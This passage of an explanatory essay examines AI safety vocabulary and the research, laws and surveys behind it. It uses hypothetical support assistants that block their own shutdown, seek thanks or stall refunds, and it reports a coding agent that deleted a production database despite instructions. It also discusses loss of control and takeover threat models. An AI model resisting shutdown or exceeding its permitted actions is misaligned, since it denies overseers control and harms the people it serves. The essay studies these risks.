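| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having an AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is the reason many researchers expect advanced AI systems to resist being switched off. The support assistant that seeks thanks and the one that seeks a high score have different goals, but neither can achieve its goal while switched off.

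According to the survey's abstract, only 21% of the experts had "heard of" instrumental convergence. The detailed results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well and another 16% knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. Some terms from outside safety were also unfamiliar. Everyone knew something about machine learning algorithms, but 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a way of modelling how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

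The respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements. According to the abstract, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although the body of the paper gives 77%. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention. People may have had different catastrophes in mind. One respondent thought the main misconception was that the danger comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harms to society, such as fake news and growing inequality.

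Experts who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

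Concern about AI could also lead people to learn the terms, because those who already worry have more reason to read about the dangers. The safety researchers in the sample probably strengthen the correlation, since they know the vocabulary and presumably chose their work because the risks concerned them. People interested in safety may also have been more likely to answer the email.

People can also have the idea without being familiar with the term. Although 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

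The survey included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell about alignment and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk, and then asked for their views again. Concern rose slightly, but the 87 people who got that far were too few to show that the texts had caused the increase. Unfamiliarity may still matter, since a short text can't replace knowledge of a whole literature. The experiment also didn't test the effect of the words themselves, because nobody read the same argument in two different vocabularies.

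### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied whether researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. From 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences since 2020, they picked out 6,442 on safety or ethics, using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and then a check with a language model. They counted the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety and the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics. Only 609 papers matched keywords from both lists.

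They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. Of these links, 83.1% joined two authors from the same camp. If the authors had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, the figure would have been about half.

The finding probably leaves out many of the people who cross the divide. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. These figures imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every link between the two. If the calculation covers only these two groups, 4.9 of every 5.9 links fall within a group, or 83.1%, which is exactly the published total. The two groups are therefore quite separate, but authors who had used both sets of keywords, and so belong to neither group,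 made up 51% of the regular authors in the network.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two. But when they shuffled the community labels at random, the same authors still lay on 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from some people having a great many co-authors, not from the divide between safety and ethics.

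Roytburg and Miller used words to assign researchers to camps, so their study can't show that words keep researchers apart. People who work together also come to talk alike. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and point to separate conferences, funding and university departments. The two camps may also read each other's work without writing papers together. Jha and colleagues describe the study as evidence about citations, but Roytburg and Miller deliberately studied co-authorship instead, and warn that it doesn't measure the kind of influence that citations capture.

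In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) asked whether AI researchers treat harm to Black people as a matter of safety. A language model sorted 69,290 conference papers by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none had race as its main subject.

The sorting method explains some of this. The model had to put each paper into a single class, and Silva's definitions placed discrimination under ethics, and misalignment and catastrophic risk under safety. Silva calls these definitions the study's main design decision. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in terms of safety, a result that depends less on the definitions. Silva argues that the accepted scope of "safety" affects which research can get funding. If so, these researchers may be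 losing money because of how the word is used, but a count of papers can't show how their work would have fared under another name.

### A shared dictionary

If confusion over terms slows research, clearing it up should be worth funding. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list a standard taxonomy, meaning an agreed set of terms and definitions, among the priorities for AI security. They first interviewed senior experts. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society then refined the list and scored each item's importance, and seven more experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. Each item's cost-effectiveness score weighed its importance against the effort required and how much other people were already doing about it.

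The taxonomy came ninth for cost-effectiveness and didn't reach the top ten for importance, so the experts thought it fairly cheap and somewhat useful. The ranking reflects the opinions of about 20 people and doesn't measure whether a taxonomy would improve research. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its advice. This conflict of interest is a bigger reason for caution about the item in second place, specifications for testing AI systems by attacking them, than about the taxonomy.

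The agenda covers security rather than alignment, but the meaning of "AI security" has broadened in much the same way. According to Gekker and colleagues, early work concentrated on inputs that fool a model and on corrupted training data. Their definition also includes containing AI agents that may be malicious, which Bostrom would count as part of the control problem.

### Splitting "alignment" into six problems

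Some researchers want to stop talking about a single alignment problem. An informal precursor to Jha and colleagues' three ideals lists six problems, each of which at least some people call "the alignment problem". Each would raise a different question at the support desk.

| Problem | What the company might ask |
|---|---|
| Preventing a takeover by AI agents that develop goals of their own | Could the assistant seize powers that we never gave it? |
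| Making an AI's reasoning intelligible | Can we see why it posted a new plug for a dangerous toaster? |
| Making an AI good at tasks as people specify them | Does it read order numbers correctly? |
| Strengthening human agency instead of eroding it | Can staff and customers still make their own decisions? |
| Teaching advanced AI agents what people value | Does it know what matters to our customers? |
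| Getting good long-term results for society | What happens if every shop uses an assistant like this? |

Using separate names for the problems makes people say how they think the problems are connected. A popular view in the late 2010s was that an advanced AI agent would either have learned human values or try to take over. If that were right, teaching an AI human values would solve most of the problems on the list, and one word would be enough. Someone who has to use six names has to argue for this view rather than assume it. A critic can then reply that an AI may understand human values without pursuing them.

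Many machine learning researchers use "alignment" for work that makes a model more reliable at its tasks. People who fear an AI takeover often dismiss the same work as ordinary product development labeled as safety. Separate names for reliability and takeover prevention would help the two groups discuss whether more reliable models make a takeover less likely.

However, the six problems overlap. Reading an AI's reasoning, for example, is useful mostly for solving the others. People also need a name for the whole group, just as "ethics" covers the very different questions that philosophers work on. The list hasn't become standard, but the three ideals that developed from it appeared at ICML, another leading machine learning conference, in 2026.

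### Critch's definitions and "existential safety"

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) used "existential safety" to mean protection against human extinction and distinguished it from safety in general. They accepted that solutions for present-day systems might carry over to more powerful ones, but warned that a technique that worked only on today's systems could give people a false sense of security.

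Later that year, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) objected that some websites treated "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" as near-synonyms. He defines AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, including accidents with self-driving cars, and AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. AI ethics is about the principles that developers and AI systems should follow, and AI governance is about identifying and enforcing norms for them. AI alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what a person or institution wants, which Critch calls intent alignment, or to succeed in doing it, which he calls impact alignment.

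About half of his reason for writing was a worry that alignment would not be enough. Alignment research usually considers one person and one AI, but humanity's survival may depend on interactions among a great many people and AI systems. Suppose a customer's AI agent argues with a shop's AI assistant about a refund. Each does what its owner wants, but they exchange ten thousand messages without settling anything, and aligning either one more closely with its owner might only prolong the argument.

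Critch also scored research areas by how much they help existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective. He gave learning people's preferences 1 out of 10 and accountability 8. His definitions came with a ranking of research, much as Dai said Christiano's did, but Critch presented the ranking separately, where people could dispute it.

Christiano disputed it in the comments. He still saw alignment as a direct way to make AI less dangerous. He added that organisations could use the same techniques as individuals, and that AI systems representing different people could deal with one another through markets and democracies. Critch replied that giving everybody a more powerful agent wouldn't automatically make society healthier and might hasten its destruction. He thought existential failure was more likely to come from other problems than from individual systems being misaligned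 with their users or creators. Christiano suspected that they differed mostly over how large the various risks were. Having separate terms didn't settle that disagreement, but it made it easier to identify.

Using different terms for safety, ethics and existential safety doesn't have to divide the fields. In an interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), Critch says that work on both present-day safety and present-day ethics contributes to existential safety.

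Some writers have adopted the term "existential safety". *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021), a blog post by a former colleague, recommends Critch's definitions, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a book chapter, describes itself as a history of existential safety. The chapter also uses "the alignment problem", so the new term hasn't replaced the old one. It couldn't do so everywhere, because it doesn't apply to an assistant that merely sends useless letters.

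Critch's broad definition of "safety" may be harder to establish. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a group's manifest concept, the one its members believe they use, from its operative concept, the one that determines how they apply the word. Researchers could accept Critch's definition as their manifest concept and still leave out biased algorithms when they apply the word "safety".

### "Goalcraft" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

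Another proposal is to replace "alignment" with two words. "Aimability" means getting an AI to do what its maker or user intends, whether that is good or bad, and "goalcraft" means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. The assistant that stalls refunds on the company's orders has been successfully aimed at a badly chosen goal. People who favour these words think researchers have neglected the choice of goals partly because it has no name of its own, while work on aiming gives them results they can measure and publish. This is Dai's concern in another form, and it lacks direct evidence for the same reason.

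People who use this pair of words assume that the method of aiming doesn't depend on the goal. Gabriel gives a reason to doubt this, since reinforcement learning may suit some moral theories better than others. His work on choosing principles would count as goalcraft, but he calls it value alignment. Neither of the new words seems to be widely used.

Some people in online discussions use the deliberately clumsy term "AI notkilleveryoneism". Its meaning is clear, so a company could hardly claim progress in it by making its chatbot more polite. Others object that journalists and officials will not take a field with that name seriously, and prefer "extinction risk from AI", which is just as clear. Both names are too narrow for anyone who worries about a future in which humans survive but lose all influence.

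### Keeping the word and adding a qualifier

Jha and colleagues would keep the term "alignment" but have researchers state, each time they use it, what they are aligning and to what. They give the same advice for talking to policymakers.

One suggestion is to use "preference alignment" for experiments on present-day models by people who are worried about a future AI takeover. A model is aligned in this sense if it has something like preferences and these are desirable by a stated standard. A critic could then deny that the model has preferences, or question the standard, without arguing about whether a takeover is likely. Researchers who fear a takeover could discuss among themselves whether the experiment is evidence about much more powerful systems.

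Using these terms carefully also means distinguishing a goal for society from a property of a model. Suppose a developer wants to stop people gradually losing power to AI, and tries to make its chatbots flatter users less. One way is to give a model better access to the facts so that it can contradict people. But, like training against made-up facts, this might make the model more aware of its own situation, and it would let the developer overrule users' beliefs. An engineer can't tell from the goal of "preventing disempowerment" which of these effects matters most.

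Jha and colleagues' most practical proposal is for conferences to divide alignment papers into separate tracks, with reviewers who know each area. They cite data from Roytburg and Miller, who drew nearly the opposite conclusion and called for joint tracks, mixed panels of reviewers and tests that measure both fairness and resistance to misuse. Both could be partly right. Specialists are better at finding mistakes in a proof or a social survey, but separate tracks would give the two camps even fewer reasons to meet. Jha and colleagues are cautious about the division because they don't want their three ideals to become the only ones available.

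Adding a qualifier is the easiest of the proposals to adopt. Nobody has to rename a conference or learn a new word, and older papers remain easy to find. It is also the proposal researchers have most clearly taken up, since "intent alignment" and "value alignment" were in use long before Jha and colleagues gave their advice. But qualifiers multiply, and readers have to look up each one. The literature already includes "thick", "collective", "socioaffective", "decolonial" and "bidirectional" alignment.

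Even similar qualifiers can mislead. "Impact alignment" and "outcome alignment" both sound as if they are about results, but Critch uses the first to mean that an AI succeeds in doing what somebody wants, while Bensinger uses the second for good results.

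## The terms in law, official reports and public debate

Lawmakers have less freedom than researchers to qualify "alignment" when the word seems ambiguous, because companies may have to follow their wording for years. In official texts, "alignment" usually describes a property that an AI model ought to have, and "loss of control" describes an outcome to prevent. Official texts don't give "specification" a comparable role, although some definitions cover specification failures under another name.

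### "Alignment with human intent"

Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Recitals explain the law's aims without creating duties of their own.

The phrase links control to alignment but defines neither, and it doesn't specify whose intent counts. At the support desk, it could be the model developer's, the company's or the customer's. If it is the company's, the assistant that stalls refunds because the company told it to is aligned, and the phrase doesn't cover the harm to customers. The phrase also leaves open whether alignment concerns what the assistant is trying to do, as in Christiano's definition, or only what it does.

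The Act uses the word differently where it requires developers to document how they adapt these models, "including alignment and fine-tuning". Here alignment is a stage of training, like the one that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A developer could complete this stage and still have a model that doesn't do what anybody intended.

Jha and colleagues use the Act to argue that a demand to audit "alignment" doesn't specify what to audit. The Act's discussion of auditing doesn't distinguish between their three ideals, so an official who ordered an alignment audit would have no clear basis for choosing between, say, a test for bias and a test for self-replication.

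They are right about the word on its own. Suppose a law simply required an alignment audit of every support assistant. One auditor could check whether the assistant reads order numbers correctly, another whether it gives smaller refunds to customers with foreign names, and a third whether it would edit its own satisfaction records. An assistant could pass any one of these audits and fail the other two.

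The argument is weaker against the EU's rules as a whole. The recital itself mentions harmful bias and self-replication separately from alignment. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign to show how they will comply with the Act, is more detailed. Its safety and security chapter lists model tendencies that could create a large-scale risk, with separate entries for misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and power-seeking. The ability to self-replicate is on a separate list of capabilities. A company that follows the code therefore can't claim to have covered power-seeking by testing for bias.

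But the code doesn't explain its two entries on misalignment. Its glossary defines "deception", "near miss" and "including", but not "alignment", "intent" or "values". The only clarification is an example of misalignment with values, disregard for fundamental rights. The entries also overlap, since discrimination violates a fundamental right. Separating intent from values still lets an assessor say what is wrong with the assistant that stalls refunds.

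The code also sets priorities that the word "alignment" would have hidden. It specifies four systemic risks for companies to assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bias isn't one of the four, though non-discrimination is on a longer list of examples that companies use when looking for further risks. Someone mainly worried about biased AI can see and object to how much weight the code gives that concern.

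### "Loss of control"

The code defines loss of control as the risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition in the 2026 safety report, which applies only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the code's definition with the one in the previous edition of that report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". In one of their examples, a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. They think the code's definition covers this case because nobody could reliably direct the agent. The report's definition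 doesn't cover it, because people easily regained control.

This interpretation takes the code's sentence out of context. The code lists loss of control as a *systemic* risk, which must come from a model's high-impact capabilities and have a significant effect on the EU market. One deleted database wouldn't qualify, but the same unreliability in a model that thousands of companies use might. The code therefore covers many kinds of failure, but only when they happen on a large scale.

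A bill introduced in 2025 by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control more broadly. In the passage that Stix and colleagues quote, the term includes acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope, pursuing unintended goals and subverting shutdown mechanisms. The list ends with AI that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". If "harmful to humanity" applies only to this last item, the support assistant that posted a plug to earn thanks counts as loss of control, because it pursued an unintended goal. Researchers would call that goal misgeneralisation. If the phrase applies to the whole list, hardly anything that happens at a support desk would count.

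Suppose the assistant whose goal is to protect toaster owners blocks its shutdown for one night, and the company cuts its power in the morning. This case fits some of the definitions but not others.

| Text | Core of the definition | Does the blocked shutdown count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Humans can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | It fits the wording but is too small to be a systemic risk |
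| *International AI Safety Report* | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No, because the company could cut the power |
| Bengio and colleagues | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No, because cutting the power was cheap |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | A list of failures that includes subverting shutdown | Yes, unless every item requires harm to humanity |

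Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the 2025 report left unclear whether loss of control included cases where recovery was possible but very difficult and expensive. The 2026 wording includes them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording because that wording limits the term to catastrophes, which need a different kind of emergency response. It also bases its plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and notes that people could lose control permanently without dying out. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses "no clear path to regaining control".

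A narrow definition provides no name for smaller failures that might serve as warnings. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, wasn't a loss of control in the 2026 report's sense, since people could still stop the agents. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They place the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold adapted from an American government risk assessment.

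To find out which cases researchers have in mind, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, most of which never used the term "loss of control". They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the damage. The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the scenarios ended in human extinction. None of the 12 was a mere deviation, so officials can learn little from the best-developed scenarios about the milder failures that the bill's wording could cover. The method is also rough, because the same dollar figure was used for a scenario's severity and for how hard it was to stop, so the graph can't show a disaster that is severe but short.

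Official texts mostly treat misalignment as one possible cause of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control would require AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Misalignment affects the propensity. The support assistant held back only by restrictions has the propensity but not the opportunity.

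People could also lose control without a misaligned AI. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases in which people passively cede control, as the support company would if it let the assistant settle every refund until nobody on the staff knew how. Stix and colleagues add "pure malfunctions", which they think might still happen even if researchers solved alignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that most definitions concern control of the AI itself, whereas people ultimately care about control of things such as their food supply. AI could disrupt the food supply so badly that people lost control of it, even though no AI had gained control of anything, and a law aimed only at power-seeking AI would not cover that case.

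The phrase also has older meanings. Stix and colleagues found that it can refer to a car swerving off the driver's intended path or an aircraft leaving its flight path. Drivers and pilots can often recover in these cases. An official who knows the term from road or air safety could therefore underestimate a warning from Bengio and colleagues, whose definition excludes anything people can easily correct.

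### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would have a new team on criminal misuse and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

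Journalists saw a bigger change. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, described a significant shift in Britain's approach to AI safety. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported experts' alarm about what the institute would no longer study.

Whether Britain dropped safety depends on what "safety" means. Meyer recalls that the government set up the institute to deal with dangers such as AI-made weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligence. If "AI safety" covers only catastrophes, most of the work could continue under the new name, but under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition, which includes bias, the institute gave up part of AI safety. Kyle's assurance that nothing would change was too strong, since he announced a new team in the same statement.

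The press release gave only examples in which people misuse AI, so a reader could wonder whether the institute would still study AI systems that resist control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) cited the 2025 safety report in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves". He also said that other government programmes would deal with bias. He wrote that the new name matched "public expectations" of such an institute, but he cited no evidence of those expectations.

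The word "security" fits an AI that behaves like an attacker. Gekker and colleagues include research on "self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the computers it runs on, among their most cost-effective priorities. The word fits less well when nobody is attacking. The assistant that cancelled both kettles made a mistake while trying to help, which few people would consider a matter for a security institute.

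### "Putting values" into machines

Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, argued in an essay that AI is difficult to align with human values because people have never agreed on one idea of the good life, so there is no single set of values to align it with. He then published a reply from Russell in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell thought the essay had attacked a straw man, since nobody he knew of in alignment research believed in a single universal set of values that they would put into a machine. He considered that idea a mistake to avoid, for the same reason that he rejects fixed objectives.

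Russell blamed the confusion on the word "value". In everyday use, people's values help them resolve moral dilemmas. Russell meant the technical sense used in economics and AI, where value is roughly how desirable something is to somebody and applies to anything "from pizza to paradise". A customer's preference for a white toaster over a black one is part of her values in this sense, but a reader who hears that a shop has aligned its assistant with her values will probably think of honesty or religion.

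He recommended talking about "preferences" instead. A machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences, which he thought practical because Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. The machine wouldn't need to resolve moral dilemmas. Unlike the question of human survival, these have good arguments on both sides, and a machine could get most of them wrong without causing a catastrophe.

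Gardels's misreading was understandable, since Russell himself had used the phrase "value alignment". In the passage from *Human Compatible* (2019) that he sent to *Noema*, Russell already called this misreading the most common misunderstanding of his proposal. AI companies have since made the misreading more natural by publishing documents such as Anthropic's constitution, because "putting in values" fairly describes part of what developers do, even though it describes Russell's proposal poorly.

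Replacing "values" with "preferences" also leaves part of Gardels's question unanswered. Russell pointed out that a simple AI that maximised the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences would respect different values in different places. Where preferences conflict, any decision-maker has to make trade-offs, whether an AI, the United Nations or Microsoft. But adding up everyone's satisfaction is itself a moral rule, which some people reject. Russell made another moral judgement when he said that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief that requires killing them. Most people would agree, but a machine couldn't reach that conclusion just by predicting what each person prefers.

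### How the terms may sound to a lay reader

Other words in the debate probably mislead too. "Control" suggests a person at the levers, or one side holding another down. It raises the useful question of who is in charge, but may also bring to mind the rebellious robots of science fiction. "Loss of control" sounds like an accident, such as a car skidding on ice, and implies that people had control before.

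People also use "alignment" to talk about car wheels and political allies. Applied to AI, the word may suggest a small adjustment to a machine that basically works or, with "values" added, moral instruction. "Specification" sounds like paperwork, as if somebody filled in an order wrongly and can correct it. That fits the case of the manager who scored closed tickets, but not that of the assistant that learned to seek thanks even though its objective was sound.

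If these guesses are right, the choice of word could affect whom people blame. A customer who hears that a shop's AI assistant has a "control problem" might ask for an off switch, while one who hears "specification problem" might ask who wrote its instructions. This argument rests on ordinary usage, not research. There appears to be no published experiment testing whether people react differently when the same danger is called a "control problem", an "alignment problem" or a "loss of control". The available studies vary other words or compare different dangers.

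### Experiments with words

An American survey of 2,000 people, published in 2019, asked each person whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", chosen at random, need careful management. Most people agreed, whichever term they read. On a scale where total agreement counted as 2, the average was 1.49 for "AI", 1.46 for "AI and robots" and 1.40 for "robots". Differences this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the wording had no effect.

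The same survey found that the choice of term can change what people think a subject includes. Respondents were asked which of ten applications used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", with the term again chosen at random. The term clearly affected the answers for nine of the ten, including driverless cars and Google Translate. So a new name for AI risk might change which dangers people picture, even if it didn't change how worried they were.

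In another part of the survey, people rated the importance of 13 challenges in governing AI. Value alignment averaged 2.55 and critical failures of AI systems 2.47, but all 13 averages lay between 2.47 and 2.62. These two challenges are different problems, so the small gap between their ratings is also weak evidence about vocabulary.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "wants" something, affects readers' views. Participants answered questions, including some about humans losing control to AI, before and after reading briefing material that used more or less of this language. They also wrote about AI in their own words, so that the researchers could see whether they had picked up the style. The experiment did not compare different names for the risk of losing control.

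### Which messages move people?

Campaigners have tested whole messages rather than single terms. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times.

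Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This kind of test measures only relative appeal. A message can come last because people find it unconvincing, or because they find it convincing but care more about their jobs. The second is quite possible, since Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. A popular theme also doesn't necessarily lead to political action. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

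Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One message, in which a user said an AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Better messages about existential risk might have scored higher. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of a term such as "alignment". Several authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on communication, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work.

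A real example may help more than a new term. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by quoting leaders of AI companies, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

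In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers people had dismissed as conjecture now seemed real to them.

The story probably did help, but the test can't show how much. Engagious gives no scores or numbers of participants. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is "dehumanizing". Any of these changes could have affected the reactions. The story also prompted participants to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films. Familiar stories made the danger easier to picture, but they may also have led people to imagine an AI that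 hates humans.

### Technical terms or plain descriptions?

One argument for keeping the technical terms is that policy depends on the distinctions they make. "AI that escapes" could describe a misaligned model, a badly built sandbox or a stolen copy of a model, and each needs a different rule. Technical terms also help a field recruit, because a student who hears of "alignment" can search for papers, courses and jobs under that name, which is much harder with a phrase like "making sure AI turns out well".

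Plain descriptions can also produce rules that are popular but incomplete. Engagious's groups supported requiring an easily understood "kill switch". A working switch would deal with the assistant that blocks its own shutdown. But with the assistant that sends useless letters, as with Wiener's factory owner, a switch wouldn't help until somebody noticed that something was wrong.

The case for plain descriptions is that a distinction has little effect on policy if voters and legislators can't follow it. Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups were more willing to accept specific measures, such as government tests and compulsory incident reports, than "more regulation" in general. In the first round, participants supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This suggests the public can back useful rules without learning what alignment means, though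 agreeing with a proposal in a focus group is much easier than voting on it.

Trippenbach and colleagues go further and recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. They hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to laws that reduce AI risks more broadly. But laws that address one set of harms may not address the other. A government could respond to worried parents by restricting chatbots that act as children's companions, which would not show whether an AI agent resists being switched off. The strategy is more promising for measures that help with both, such as independent testing, but whoever decides what to test still has to distinguish between the two sets of harms.

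Precise wording doesn't always have to be technical. The EU code's definition of loss of control uses the ordinary verbs "direct", "modify" and "shut down", and an assessor can check each one separately. The company can shut down and retrain the assistant that seeks thanks, but can't reliably direct it. On most days the company can direct the assistant that protects toaster owners, but can't shut it down when it thinks customers are in danger. A customer who had never heard of alignment could understand both descriptions, and an engineer could tell from them that the two assistants need different repairs.
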